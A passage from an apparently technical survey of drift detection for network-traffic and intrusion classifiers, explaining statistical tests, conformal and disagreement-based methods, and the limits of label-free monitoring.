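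Unlike the KS statistic, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far values move. For a single feature, it equals the area between the two cumulative curves, which is the average distance the values in one window would have to move to match the other. If 2% of flows go from lasting one second to lasting 1,000 seconds, the KS statistic is only 0.02, but the Wasserstein distance is about 20 seconds. If all packets are the same size and each grows by 10 bytes, the KS statistic is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 10 bytes. The distance is in the feature's units, so a detector has to normalise it before combining features.

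Soukup and colleagues used both measures on the Czech traffic. They chose the KS test for individual services, which had fewer than a thousand flows per day in their samples, and the normalised Wasserstein distance for the traffic as a whole. They describe both as having a 5% threshold, but 5% is a false-alarm rate for the KS test, whereas 0.05 is a size of shift for the Wasserstein distance and does not set a false-alarm rate.

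### Weighting the features that matter

A change in a feature that the classifier barely uses should matter less than a change in one that it depends on. The detector that Soukup and colleagues ran on the Czech traffic, Model-based Feature Weight Drift Detection (MFWDD), therefore weights each feature by its importance to the classifier. It computes a severity sᵢ for each feature, such as the normalised Wasserstein distance, and adds them up:

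S = Σ wᵢsᵢ

The weights wᵢ are the feature importances that the trained classifier supplies, scaled to add up to 1. MFWDD raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold. In an invented case with three features, the weights might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the severities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. The weighted severity is 0.042, below a threshold of 0.05. A plain average would be 0.11 and would raise an alarm over a feature that hardly affects the predictions. (The earlier paper by Jančička and colleagues also divides the sum by the number of features, which would make S shrink as features are added. The later version drops this.)

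Soukup and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted detection over the year, both for the frozen classifier and for the copy that they retrained after each alarm:

| | Alarms | Mean severity | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, weighted | 191 | 0.053 | 0.546 |
| Frozen, unweighted | 335 | 0.086 | 0.546 |
| Retrained, weighted | 33 | 0.029 | 0.857 |
| Retrained, unweighted | 28 | 0.026 | 0.856 |

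Soukup and colleagues conclude that weighted severity follows F1 more closely, but the alarm counts alone don't establish this. The frozen classifier was inaccurate from March onwards, for roughly 300 days, so if each window covered one day, the unweighted detector's 335 alarms may be closer to the right number than the weighted detector's 191. The weighted detector must have raised no alarm on at least 100 days when the classifier was performing badly. The weights made almost no difference to the retrained copy's F1. The researchers expect them to help more when a classifier has a long list of features, many of them unimportant. That seems reasonable, but this comparison doesn't test it.

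MFWDD also missed some of the decay, such as the fall in F1 between May and July, when severity barely changed. Soukup and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to trigger retraining more often. But harmless weekend changes sometimes bring severity close to the existing threshold, so a lower one would probably cause false alarms on many weekends.

Drago and colleagues track feature importances. Their detector shuffles one feature at a time within a batch and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. This needs no labels, because it compares the classifier's predictions only with each other. A feature whose shuffling changes 30% of predictions in the reference batch and 3% in the new one has lost most of its influence. The detector averages these relative changes over the most important features and runs an ordinary one-dimensional drift test on the result. An analyst can also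 see from an alarm which features the classifier now depends on.

### Testing many features together

Testing features separately can miss a change in how they are related. If long flows used to have large packets and short flows small ones, and the pairing reverses, the overall distributions of flow length and packet size can stay the same. No single-feature test would then detect the change, and neither would a weighted sum of the tests' results.

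Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors instead. It needs a measure of similarity between two observations a and b, and a common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how near counts as near. If r and r′ are different observations from the reference window and d and d′ are different observations from the recent one, then

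MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(d, d′) − 2 · average k(r, d)

The result is close to zero when both windows come from the same distribution, because observations are then as similar across windows as within them. It grows when observations resemble others from their own window more than those from the other window.

The usual way to set a threshold is a permutation test. The detector pools the two windows, shuffles the observations into two new groups, recalculates the MMD, and repeats this many times. It raises an alarm at the 5% level if the real MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. This can take a lot of computation, since two windows of 5,000 observations have 25 million cross-pairs, and 100 shuffles bring that to 2.5 billion.

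In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation by splitting the windows into batches. For each batch, their method calculates the distance from training data to reference data and from training data to recent data. A paired t-test then checks whether the two distances differ on average. The method needs the distance to the reference data as a baseline because some measures, including the Wasserstein distance, are above zero even for two samples from the same distribution. With 50 batches of 100 observations, this takes about a million cross-pairs instead of 2.5 billion. In their simulations with a fixed computing budget, batching detected more drift than permutation tests on the full windows.

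A test that can detect more kinds of change won't necessarily give better results on real traffic. Soukup and colleagues tried maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with several similarity measures and sensitivity levels, and found no benefit for classifying services. MMD also made it harder to identify which features had drifted, which an operator would need to know to find the cause.

### Testing the classifier's scores and activations

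The same shift in the inputs can ruin one classifier's accuracy without harming another's. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two classifiers that learned from different features of the same data. After the data shift, only one classifier's boundary still separates the classes. A detector that uses only the inputs would treat both cases alike, which Sethi and Kantardzic say is why such detectors raise many false alarms.

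Testing the classifier's scores brings the classifier into the comparison. The scores also form a single series, so a KS test is enough, as in the example above. (The anomaly-detection system of Han and colleagues calibrates its scores before comparing them.) Sethi and Kantardzic's own method, Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), uses only part of the score distribution. It measures the share of observations that fall in the classifier's margin, the region around the boundary where the classifier is uncertain:

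margin density = observations in the margin / all observations

A marked change in this share raises an alarm. On six datasets with artificial drift and four from cybersecurity, MD3 raised significantly fewer false alarms than detectors that test input features, and it performed about as well as a detector with all the labels.

These results are encouraging, but nobody knows exactly when most real data drifted, which makes it hard to count false alarms and misses. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) therefore inserts simulated drift into seven real data streams, for example by changing the share of each class or permuting features. Researchers then know when the drift occurred, but simulated drift may not resemble drift in real network traffic.

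MD3 also depends on the classifier's certainty changing when the data change. Alalawi's intrusion classifiers confidently labelled unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. Such attacks would fall outside the margin, where MD3 doesn't count them directly. If they were a small share of the traffic, the margin density would hardly change.

A detector can also examine the activations that produce the scores. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Navigating the Latent Manifold* for a neural network that labels flows as benign or attack. Their system, DriftXpert, freezes all layers except the last, groups the resulting activations into clusters, and checks for outliers at regular intervals. They designed it to work without stored historical traffic, which may contain sensitive information about users.

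Zha and colleagues justify this by noting that the last layer is linear, so the output is w · z + b for activations z. If the output for a given flow changes, z must have changed too. But z can also change without affecting the output, by moving at right angles to w, and a network with many activations has many such directions. A test on activations can therefore detect more changes than a test on the scores, including more that don't affect the predictions.

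### Judging one flow at a time

All the methods so far compare groups of observations. Another approach is to assess each new flow or file individually, which shows analysts where to look first. Transcend, a system by Jordaney and colleagues, does this with conformal p-values. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) explains how the system works and introduces an improved version called Transcendent.

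The method starts with a nonconformity score α, a number that is higher the less an example resembles other examples of a class. It could be the distance from the middle of the class, or the share of decision trees that disagree with the prediction. When the classifier assigns a new example to a class, the system compares the example's score α* with the scores of calibration examples from that class:

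p = (number of calibration examples with α ≥ α*) / (number of calibration examples)

If the classifier labels a flow benign and only 10 of 500 benign calibration flows are at least as unusual, its p-value is 0.02. The system rejects the prediction if the p-value is below the threshold for that class, and sends the flow to an analyst or another tool. Calibration needs labels because the thresholds are meant to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, but the system needs no new labels once it is running. Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of all predictions.

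When a new example belongs to none of the known classes, its conformal p-values can all be low, but the classifier's confidence scores still add up to 1.

The original Transcend retrained the classifier once for every training example, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. They instead set aside some data for calibration, and this version took 11.5 hours. A second version, which took about 36 hours, divides the training data into ten parts, uses each in turn for calibration, and takes a majority vote.

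They tested these versions on about 259,000 Android apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on the following four years. The task was malware detection rather than traffic classification, but the data covers a long period with natural drift. In the ten-part version, the classifier's average F1 over the four years was 0.48 without rejection and 0.95 on the predictions the system accepted. When the classifier's probabilities replaced p-values, F1 on accepted predictions was only 0.53. The version with a single calibration set did less well, raising F1 from 0.44 to 0.76.

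With the single calibration set, the rejected predictions had an F1 of zero, which means that the classifier had correctly flagged none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude from this that every rejected prediction would have been wrong. But F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier correctly labelled benign, so the system could have rejected any number of those without changing the score. That matters because each rejection takes an analyst's time. The systems rejected about 26 apps per day on average, and the rate rose over the years.

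Barbero and colleagues also criticise the original test of Transcend, which simulated drift by joining two different malware datasets. By one measure, the training and test distributions differed by 697 in that test and by about 190 in their own, so the original test probably made drift look easier to detect than it is. Any test that creates drift by switching datasets may have the same problem.

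### Learning a better distance

A conformal p-value is only as good as the nonconformity score it is computed from. With hundreds of features, most points are far from most others, so ordinary distances become uninformative. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues try to solve this by learning a distance from the labelled training data.

CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each example x into a short vector and then reconstructs it as x̂. For pairs of examples, let d be the distance between their short vectors, and let q be 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Training minimises

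average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · average[(1 − q) · d² + q · max(0, m − d)²]

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second pulls examples of the same class together and separates examples of different classes until they are at least m apart. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

CADE then measures how far a new example is from the centre of each class, relative to how spread out that class is. It takes the median distance of the class's training examples from their centre, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between an example's distance and that median, multiplied by a constant. An example's score for the class is

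A = |distance − median distance| / MAD

If the median distance is 2 and the MAD is 0.4, a flow at a distance of 3.6 scores 4. CADE flags an example as drifting when its score exceeds 3.5 for every class.

To test this on network traffic, Yang and colleagues took benign flows and three types of attack from the 2018 CIC data, left one attack out of training at a time, and checked whether the detectors could find it. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for an autoencoder without the second training term and 0.65 for Transcend. Transcend's recall averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.47, as would happen if it found essentially all of two attacks and none of the third. Yang and colleagues used the classifier's own probability as Transcend's nonconformity score, so the failure may be due more to that choice than to conformal p-values.

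CADE's precision of 98% would also be much lower in most networks. The left-out attack probably made up more than a quarter of the test flows. If it made up 30%, CADE's precision and its recall of 93% imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.8% of other flows. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 10% if only 0.1% of flows belonged to a new attack. CADE mainly targets entirely new classes, so this test doesn't show how well it detects gradual changes within benign traffic or a known attack.

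CADE measures distance with an autoencoder that is separate from the classifier in use, so an example can be far from every class by CADE's measure and still be easy for the classifier, or close to a class and hard for the classifier. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) raises this objection and notes that it may matter when the aim is to maintain a particular model's accuracy.

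### False alarms from repeated tests and weekly cycles

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so an operator who tests daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if nothing changes. Hourly tests would give about 438. If every test uses the same reference window, the false alarms also tend to come in runs, because an unrepresentative window affects every comparison.

Testing more features makes false alarms more likely. With 100 independent features tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is over 99%. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Tan and colleagues use it in a baseline that runs a KS test on each feature.

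The correction makes each test less sensitive. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% over a year of daily tests on a single series, each test must use a significance level of 0.014%. With 1,000 scores per window, the critical value rises from 0.061 to about 0.098. The shift from 73% to 80% in the earlier example would no longer raise an alarm, even if it continued for months, because evidence does not accumulate from one day's test to the next.

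Weekly cycles cause alarms that no correction of this kind can remove, because weekend traffic differs from weekday traffic and the test is correctly detecting that difference. If the reference window contains only weekdays, a sensitive detector could raise an alarm on all 104 weekend days in a year. Operators can use a reference window that covers whole weeks, as Soukup and colleagues did, or compare each day with the same day of the week in the validated period.

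Some networks also have a yearly cycle, which is harder to allow for because confirming it takes more than a year of data. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* includes a university-like network whose daily traffic in one year had a correlation of 0.825 with the next year's, after a shift of two days. An office-like network showed no seasonal match. Comparing this September with last September would therefore make sense for the university-like network but not help much for the office-like one.

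### Accumulating evidence as a bet

Sequential tests let an operator check the data as often as they like while keeping one limit on false alarms for the whole period. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) presents them as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each observation multiplies it by some factor Sᵢ:

wealth after t bets = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_t

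The bettor may choose any factors that make each bet fair if nothing has changed, so that on average the wealth stays the same.

In the earlier example, 73% of scores fall below 0.5 when nothing has changed. A bettor who suspects the share has risen to 80% can place a bet that multiplies their wealth by 80/73 for every score below 0.5 and by 20/27 for every other score. The bet is fair, since 0.73 × 80/73 + 0.27 × 20/27 = 1. If the share really is 80%, the wealth tends to grow by about 1.3% per score and typically reaches 20 after around 230 scores.

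A wealth of 20 is enough for an alarm at the 5% level because of Ville's inequality. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) states it for any non-negative martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. For a wealth that starts at 1, it says that

P(wealth ever exceeds 1/α) ≤ α

A bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 can reach 20 at most 5% of the time, because otherwise stopping there would give an average wealth above 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit covers the entire run, however long it is, so practitioners can look at the data at any time and decide whether to continue without losing the guarantee, as *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) explains.

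*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) applies this to an image classifier with a limit of 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. On corrupted images, the wealth reached up to 10²⁰⁰. It would grow much more slowly with subtler changes.

The bet in the example relies on two convenient assumptions. The first is that the 73% is exactly known, although an estimate from 1,000 scores could easily be off by a percentage point or two. Two-sample versions of the test avoid this assumption by comparing the samples directly. The second is that the kind of change is known in advance. The bet would lose money if the share fell instead of rising. In practice, each bet has to be based on the data that have already arrived.

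Long periods without change also slow detection, because a bettor who keeps betting on a change that hasn't happened usually loses. After 1,000 unchanged scores, the wealth in the example would typically be below one millionth of its starting value. If the share then rose to 80%, the test would need about 1,300 more scores to raise an alarm, instead of 230. Restarting the bet at intervals would help, but each restart is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

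The guarantee also depends on what "no change" means. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) builds a similar test from a model's outputs, and it limits false warnings provided that new data are exchangeable with training data, meaning that their order carries no information. Network traffic is rarely exchangeable. Flows from Saturday night differ from those on Monday morning even when every week is the same, and a bettor could profit from the difference. A sequential test solves the problem of repeated looks, but an operator still has to remove the weekly cycle, for instance by betting separately on each day of the week.

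None of these bets is about accuracy. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses sequential testing to check whether a model's error rate has increased, and it limits the chance of ever raising an alarm over a harmless shift. This is much closer to what an operator wants to know, but the test needs labelled examples to calculate the error rate.

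## Which harmful changes escape detectors that have no labels?

A label-free detector will miss a change in the inputs' correct labels if the inputs look the same as before. It can also miss a change that affects only a rare class, because that class makes up so little of the data. Some methods estimate a classifier's errors without labels, but each has to assume something about how the data changed, and unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

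### If the inputs stay the same

Suppose a detector computes a number T, such as a KS statistic, an MMD, a margin density or a bettor's wealth, from a window of inputs and raises an alarm when T is large. The chance of an alarm depends only on how the inputs are distributed. If P(x) is the same as in the validated period, this chance equals the false-alarm rate, even if P(y|x) has changed.

Monitoring the classifier's scores or activations instead of its inputs doesn't help. A frozen model computes them from x, so their distribution can't change unless the distribution of x does. If a company withdraws permission for remote-desktop sessions from outside but staff keep connecting as before, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm.

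Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, expresses this limit through the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For any test,

chance of an alarm after the change − chance of an alarm before it ≤ δ

Here δ measures the difference between whole windows, so it is above zero if flows that each look normal begin to arrive in unusual combinations. A suitable detector could detect that change. If δ is zero, no detector can do better than chance.

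The limit also depends on what the detector records. Two flows can have the same packet sizes and timings but go to different addresses, so a detector that includes addresses may pick up a change that the classifier's features don't show. More features won't help if a change, such as a new company rule, happened entirely outside the network.

It is hard to know how often P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays the same. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024), a study by Concordia University and the telecom company Ericsson, points out that many methods claim to detect concept drift but only monitor P(x), on the assumption that both change together. That assumption is often reasonable, since new malware usually produces new traffic patterns. When an operator rewrites its own rules, it already knows that the old labels are out of date. The worrying changes are those that nobody announces,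 such as intruders taking over a remote-access tool that administrators already use every day.

On the Czech network, the updated classifier's F1 fell several times while drift severity barely changed. A change in P(y|x) could explain this, but so could a change in the inputs that the severity score missed.

### Experiments that change only the labels

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on CALD, a detector that monitors pretrained models for tabular data. For each new batch, CALD briefly retrains the model's last layers so that its predictions on the batch differ from its earlier ones but it stays correct on a small labelled set from the validated period. These goals conflict when the new batch resembles the validated data. When it doesn't, the model can meet both more easily, so its loss on the labelled set is lower. CALD raises an alarm when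 that loss is unusually low.

When the researchers swapped the class labels of the test batches and left the inputs alone, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's AUC for recognising the changed batches stayed within 0.03 of its value without a change. One of the nine is weak evidence, because a quirk of the data gave an AUC of 0.88 even without a change. The table shows four of the datasets. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers changed the share of each class but kept each class's inputs the same.

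| Dataset | Accuracy lost by relabelling | AUC, no change | AUC, relabelled | AUC, class shares changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 points | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Adult Income | 64.9 points | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Bank Marketing | 82.7 points | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Covertype | 87.2 points | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The researchers attribute the apparent exception, Covertype, to their sampling. They drew test cases class by class, which slightly altered the mix of inputs, and CALD detected that change.

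Changing the class proportions barely affected accuracy, but CALD detected the change on seven of the ten datasets, with AUCs of at least 0.92. It missed the change on Bank Marketing and on a diabetes dataset, where the classes' inputs overlap so much that even a large change in proportions hardly alters the input distribution, P(x). Overall, CALD mostly detected changes that did little harm while missing those that ruined the model.

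In other experiments, too, detectors without labels missed changes that affected only the labels. Sanderink pooled a model's uncertainty estimates over 10,000 images at a time. The pooled estimate detected corrupted images with an AUC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUC was exactly 0.500. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a similar test on 1.37 million loans. Relabelling had no effect on any of the four monitors, which tracked the model's features, scores, confidence and prediction entropy.

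These zeros were certain in advance because the monitors had no access to the only thing that changed. The experiments mainly confirm that no label information had leaked into the detectors. Such changes can go undetected until true labels arrive, which Solozobov notes takes 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

### How a rare class hides in the total

If attackers change their methods, P(x) does change, but only slightly when attacks are rare. With p₁ for the distribution of attacks and p₀ for that of benign flows, as before,

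P(x) = π · p₁(x) + (1 − π) · p₀(x)

Suppose p₁ becomes q₁ while π and the benign traffic stay the same. For any set of inputs A, the share of traffic that falls in A changes by

|P_new(A) − P_ref(A)| = π · |q₁(A) − p₁(A)| ≤ π

because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The KS statistic is the largest such gap over sets of the form "all values up to t". Apart from sampling noise, it can't exceed π either, whether the test uses a feature or the classifier's scores.

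For two windows of n cases each, the 5% critical value is 1.358 · √(2/n). Setting this equal to π gives the window size at which the largest possible gap just reaches the critical value:

n = 2 · (1.358/π)²

| Prevalence π | Cases needed per window | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 370 | 37 |
| 1% | about 37,000 | 370 |
| 0.1% | about 3.7 million | 3,700 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that some value completely separates the new attacks from the old ones. If the largest gap between old and new attacks is 0.5 instead of 1, the windows have to be four times as large. Even with complete separation, the test would raise an alarm only about half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it.

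In the example with 100 attacks among 100,000 flows, the classifier could go from catching 90% of attacks to catching none, while P(x) moved by at most 0.1 percentage points and accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%.

MMD has a similar limit. With a similarity measure between 0 and 1, MMD² can't exceed 2π², where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that is two millionths. The Wasserstein distance is less restricted, since a few extremely long attack flows could still change it a lot.

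These limits apply to tests on the whole distribution, but a test on only the highest scores can do much better. The KS test has to allow for random variation in the middle of the distribution, where most benign flows lie, and there is far less variation in the top 1%. An operator could count how many flows score above the alarm threshold. In the example, 1.089% of flows raise alarms, and this would drop to 0.999% if recall fell to zero. For a gap of that size, a standard comparison of two proportions would reach the 5% level with about 98,000 flows per window, while a KS test would need about 4.6 million.

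Methods that check one flow at a time, such as CADE, also avoid this limit, since a single strange flow can trigger an alarm. But they can only catch new attacks that look strange, and they produce their own false alarms.

### What a falling alert rate can mean

In windows of 98,000 flows, the loss of all recall would reduce the number of alerts from about 1,070 to 980. An operator who noticed this drop still couldn't tell what had caused it, because the alert rate combines three unknown quantities:

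alert rate = π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate

The table shows three changes that have practically the same effect on the number of alerts per million flows:

| | Attacks | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated period | 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 100 |
| Half as many attacks | 500 | 90% | 1% | 10,445 | 50 |
| Half the recall | 1,000 | 45% | 1% | 10,440 | 550 |
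| Slightly fewer false positives | 1,000 | 90% | 0.955% | 10,440 | 100 |

A fall in alerts could therefore be good news, or it could mean that the classifier now misses more than half of all attacks.

Testing the complete inputs doesn't always settle the question. Suppose half of the attackers learn to imitate benign traffic perfectly. The distribution of all traffic becomes

π · [½ · p₁(x) + ½ · p₀(x)] + (1 − π) · p₀(x) = (π/2) · p₁(x) + (1 − π/2) · p₀(x)

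The operator would see the same thing if half of the attackers had given up and benign users had taken their place. Real imitation is probably never perfect, so some difference would remain, but when attacks are rare, finding it could take a very large sample.

Estimating accuracy without new labels has the same problem. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that old labelled data and new inputs determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only under assumptions that leave a single possible P(y|x). Without such assumptions, no method works for every classifier and every kind of shift.

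Their example uses overlapping bell curves, but a single yes-or-no feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose half of the validation cases are attacks, and a classifier flags every flow with a certain pattern. The pattern appears in 90% of attacks and 30% of benign flows, so the classifier flags 60% of all flows and has an error rate of 20%. Later, it flags only 36%. There are at least two explanations:

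- Attacks have become rarer, but each class looks the same as before. Attacks then make up 10% of flows, and the error rate has risen to 28%.
- The pattern has become rarer, but P(y|x) is the same as before. The error rate has then fallen to 17%.

The unlabelled data are identical under both explanations, so an operator can't use them to tell which is right. An operator who learned this from another source could correct the old error rate by giving more weight to validation examples whose class, or whose input, had become more common.

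### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a simple method called average thresholded confidence (ATC). They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples below it equals the classifier's error rate on the validation data, and they assume that this match will hold on new data.

ATC uses labelled validation cases to set a threshold on a measure of the classifier's confidence, such as its largest class probability. The share of validation cases below the threshold equals the classifier's error rate on those cases. For example, if the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 validation cases wrong, the threshold goes just above the 80 least confident predictions. If 150 of today's 1,000 predictions fall below that threshold, ATC estimates an error rate of 15%. The estimate is correct if the number of predictions below the threshold matches the number of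 errors, even if some of those predictions are right.

On image and text datasets with many kinds of shift, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the correct threshold for the new data would generally be different, but report that the old one worked "remarkably well" in their experiments. They also accept that ATC must fail for some shifts.

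ATC seems likely to fail in intrusion detection, because it would count as correct confident mistakes about new attacks, like those Alalawi's classifiers made. If the new attacks replaced older ones that the classifier had been unsure about, the estimated accuracy could even rise while recall fell.

ATC also estimates overall accuracy, which is of little use for a rare class. At a prevalence of 0.1%, an estimate could be accurate to within one percentage point and still give no information about missed attacks.

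### Disagreement between models

Many different classifiers would fit the validated data about equally well. The deployed model's answers on new data are probably still sound if these classifiers agree on that data. Where they disagree, the training data didn't determine the answer, and the deployed model's output may be no better than a guess.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turn this idea into a detector called D3M. It works in three steps:

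1. Training produces a neural network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible outputs for each input. The average over this distribution is the deployed model's prediction.
2. Calibration repeatedly draws batches from held-out data of the validated period. For each batch, D3M samples many alternative sets of predictions and records the largest share that differs from the deployed model's predictions.
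3. In deployment, D3M computes the same maximum for a new batch and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the calibration values.

After training, D3M needs neither labels nor the training data. In tests with a 10% false-alarm rate and batches of 50 cases, it detected 69% of harmful shifts in heart-disease data from different hospitals, 74% in a newer set of photographs, and 99% in tissue images from other hospitals. With batches of 10, the rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at the larger batch size. D3M also raised few alarms on later hospital records where a model that predicted patient deaths had lost very little accuracy.

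The main assumption is that the correct label for each input hasn't changed. If the labels change but P(x) doesn't, the alternative predictions disagree exactly as often as before. The alternatives also share every layer except the last. If the earlier layers discard the information that distinguishes a new attack from benign traffic, all the alternatives will make the same mistake.

Even without concept shift, D3M can fail if the deployed model wasn't accurate enough. Other models that fit the validated data about as well as a mediocre deployed model may already disagree with it on that data as much as they do on the new data. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that in this case D3M's detection rate stays close to its false-alarm rate, no matter how much data it has.

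D3M's proof that growing disagreement implies lost accuracy requires disagreement to grow by at least twice the proof's bound on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. But disagreement between two fixed models can't grow by more than that distance, so no real shift meets the condition. The case for treating D3M's alarms as signs of harm therefore depends on its experiments.

CALD relies on a similar idea, and its results show how hard it is to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues tested it on seven shifts that lowered the model's accuracy by less than five points. On four of them, the better of two versions correctly raised no alarm at least 92% of the time. On two others, both versions nearly always raised an alarm. The researchers explain that a test without labels can't identify where the model is wrong, so it can't detect whether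 a shift has moved more of the data there.

They also tried raising an alarm only if the model's average confidence dropped as well. On harmless shifts, the average rate at which the detector correctly stayed silent rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. This is a good trade-off if the model becomes less confident when it is wrong, but if the model is confidently wrong, like Alalawi's intrusion classifiers, the extra condition could suppress a correct alarm.

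### Predicting the classifier's errors

Another approach is to train a second model to predict where the classifier will be wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines such a model with the sequential test of error rates, which would otherwise need labels.

The second model learns from labelled examples of the classifier's errors, but it doesn't have to predict them accurately. In most experiments it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, so the method uses it only to sort inputs into likely and unlikely errors. The method uses a separate labelled set to pick a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false discoveries (inputs above the cut-off on which the classifier does well) below 20%.

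In deployment, the method estimates the share of inputs with large errors by tracking the share above the cut-off and subtracting the share of false discoveries measured during calibration. Suppose that at calibration 10% of inputs were above the cut-off and 2% of all inputs were false discoveries, leaving 8% with large errors. If 15% are above the cut-off later, the estimate is 13%. The method then subtracts a margin for sampling error, chosen so that the result remains valid however often the operator checks. It raises an alarm if the result is still clearly above the validated level.

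The calculation assumes that false discoveries haven't become more common. If the extra 5% in the example are inputs that look difficult but that the classifier handles well, the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time on their data. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point.

Their largest test on natural shifts used US census data. They trained a model on each state's 2014 data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after the shift began. Of its alarms, 1.9% were false. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of harmful shifts.

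They also compared the method with Detectron, an earlier disagreement detector, on health survey data. With the largest samples, Detectron found 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new method found 74%, with 4% false alarms. Detectron also raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 samples of 100 cases that contained no shift. The way the researchers set up Detectron may have contributed to this high failure rate, but part of the problem is inherent in using disagreement. Even if the deployed classifier is right about all the new data, another classifier may fit the old data equally well and be wrong about the new.

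Predicting the classifier's errors doesn't solve the problem of new attacks. The second model was trained only on past errors, so if a new attack closely resembles benign traffic that the classifier used to get right, the model will predict a low error. Its predictions are computed from x, so a change in the labels alone wouldn't affect them.

The excess in false discoveries would matter much more for rare attacks than it did for incomes. If 0.1% of flows are attacks, an excess of one percentage point is ten times that share. An operator who raised the alarm level by one point to allow for this excess could no longer detect even a complete loss of recall.

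## How much can a few labels reveal?

A few hundred labelled alerts are enough to estimate a classifier's precision. Recall is much harder to estimate when attacks are rare, because the missed attacks lie among a huge number of benign flows. Detecting a change in P(y|x) also requires true labels, which can reveal it only for the kinds of traffic that somebody labels.

### Where traffic labels come from

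The easiest labels to collect for service identification are the server names in the TLS handshake, which don't require an analyst. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides these names. Flows don't lose their labels at random, because services that adopt ECH early drop out of the labelled data first. An operator could go on measuring high accuracy on the services that remain.

Server addresses are a poor replacement. For *Fast Real-World Classification of ECH-Enabled Applications*, Kahana, Stein and Glickman recorded traffic on a large mobile network in September 2024. About 91% of the server addresses in their training data each served only one application, but only about 10% of connections went to those addresses, because the busiest addresses serve several applications.

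Kahana and colleagues took their own labels from a commercial deep packet inspection system, which applies a set of rules to the unencrypted parts of a connection. The system can separate Facebook browsing from Facebook video, and they report that it covers about 95% of connections. But nearly half of the connections were unencrypted DNS lookups, and the system failed to identify about 19% of the rest precisely enough for training. Two of the three researchers work for the company that sells the system, so their description of its error rate as "extremely low" deserves some caution. ECH also hides some of the handshake fields that such systems use.

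Labels for attacks are harder to get. A blocklist, a list of addresses and domain names known to be malicious, can label many flows at once. But somebody has to discover a malicious server before listing it, so labels for new attacks come late. A flow to an unlisted address may also be an attack, so a blocklist can't confirm that a flow is benign.

A team that stages its own attacks knows when it launched them and from which computers, so it can label the flows immediately. An operator could stage attacks on its own network and count how many the classifier flags. This measures recall without having to search for missed attacks, but only for the attacks the team thought of.

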